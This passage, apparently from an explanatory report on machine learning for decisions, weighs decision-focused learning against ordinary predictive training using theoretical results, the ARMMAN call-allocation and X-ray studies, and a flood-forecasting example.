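Mathematical results support this explanation. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023) proves that, with enough data, ordinary fitting leads to better decisions than training for the decision if the model can represent the true pattern. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, show that ordinary fitting can still do better when the model is slightly wrong. When the model is wrong enough, training for the decision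 does better. That may be common, since *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (2025) describes fully correct models as rare in reality.

The two studies fit this pattern. ARMMAN's network was small, with two main layers, and predicted a woman's behaviour largely from facts recorded at registration. The X-ray network had 121 layers and used the whole image. But model size is only a conjectured explanation for the difference. The theorems concern idealised problems, not these networks, and nobody has tested whether a larger network would remove the advantage of decision-focused learning at ARMMAN, or whether a smaller one would make weighted training better for X-rays.

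The kind of decision may also matter. A doctor can act on every X-ray above the threshold, so each image needs an accurate probability. ARMMAN, by contrast, had only 300 calls a week for 3,000 women. Even a large error in the prediction for a woman far from the cut-off doesn't change who gets called, so decision-focused learning can trade accuracy there for a better ranking near the cut-off. This is also a conjecture, because neither study compared a limited budget with separate decisions with everything else held equal. Researchers could test this by giving the X-ray models a fixed number of follow-up scans to allocate.

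Researchers have tested the effect of the amount of data more directly, though only in simulations. Verma and colleagues found that the advantage of decision-focused learning was largest with few records and shrank as records accumulated. The tests in *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning* also showed a larger advantage with fewer records. This probably mattered at ARMMAN, because only 3% of the week-to-week changes in its training data followed a call. The network therefore had very little evidence about the effect of calls, which it most needed to predict.

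Verma and colleagues also simulated a change in the number of calls after training. A network trained for the wrong number did up to 6% worse, a modest loss. Ordinary training has a practical advantage here, because clinics with different thresholds can share one model that gives probabilities, while a model trained for one weighting of errors may need retraining when the weighting changes.

Adjusting a model's output after training works only if ordinary training produces the information the decision needs. The X-ray models estimated probabilities, which a simple formula could adjust. GraphCast produced a single smoothed forecast, with no probabilities to adjust. The developer of flood model A should therefore first train a model that gives probabilities for extreme water levels, then compare it with one trained on errors weighted by harm. Old flood records would be enough for that comparison,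 because a model's predictions don't affect how high the river rises. ARMMAN could not settle its choice from old records, because they don't show how a woman who got no call would have responded to one.
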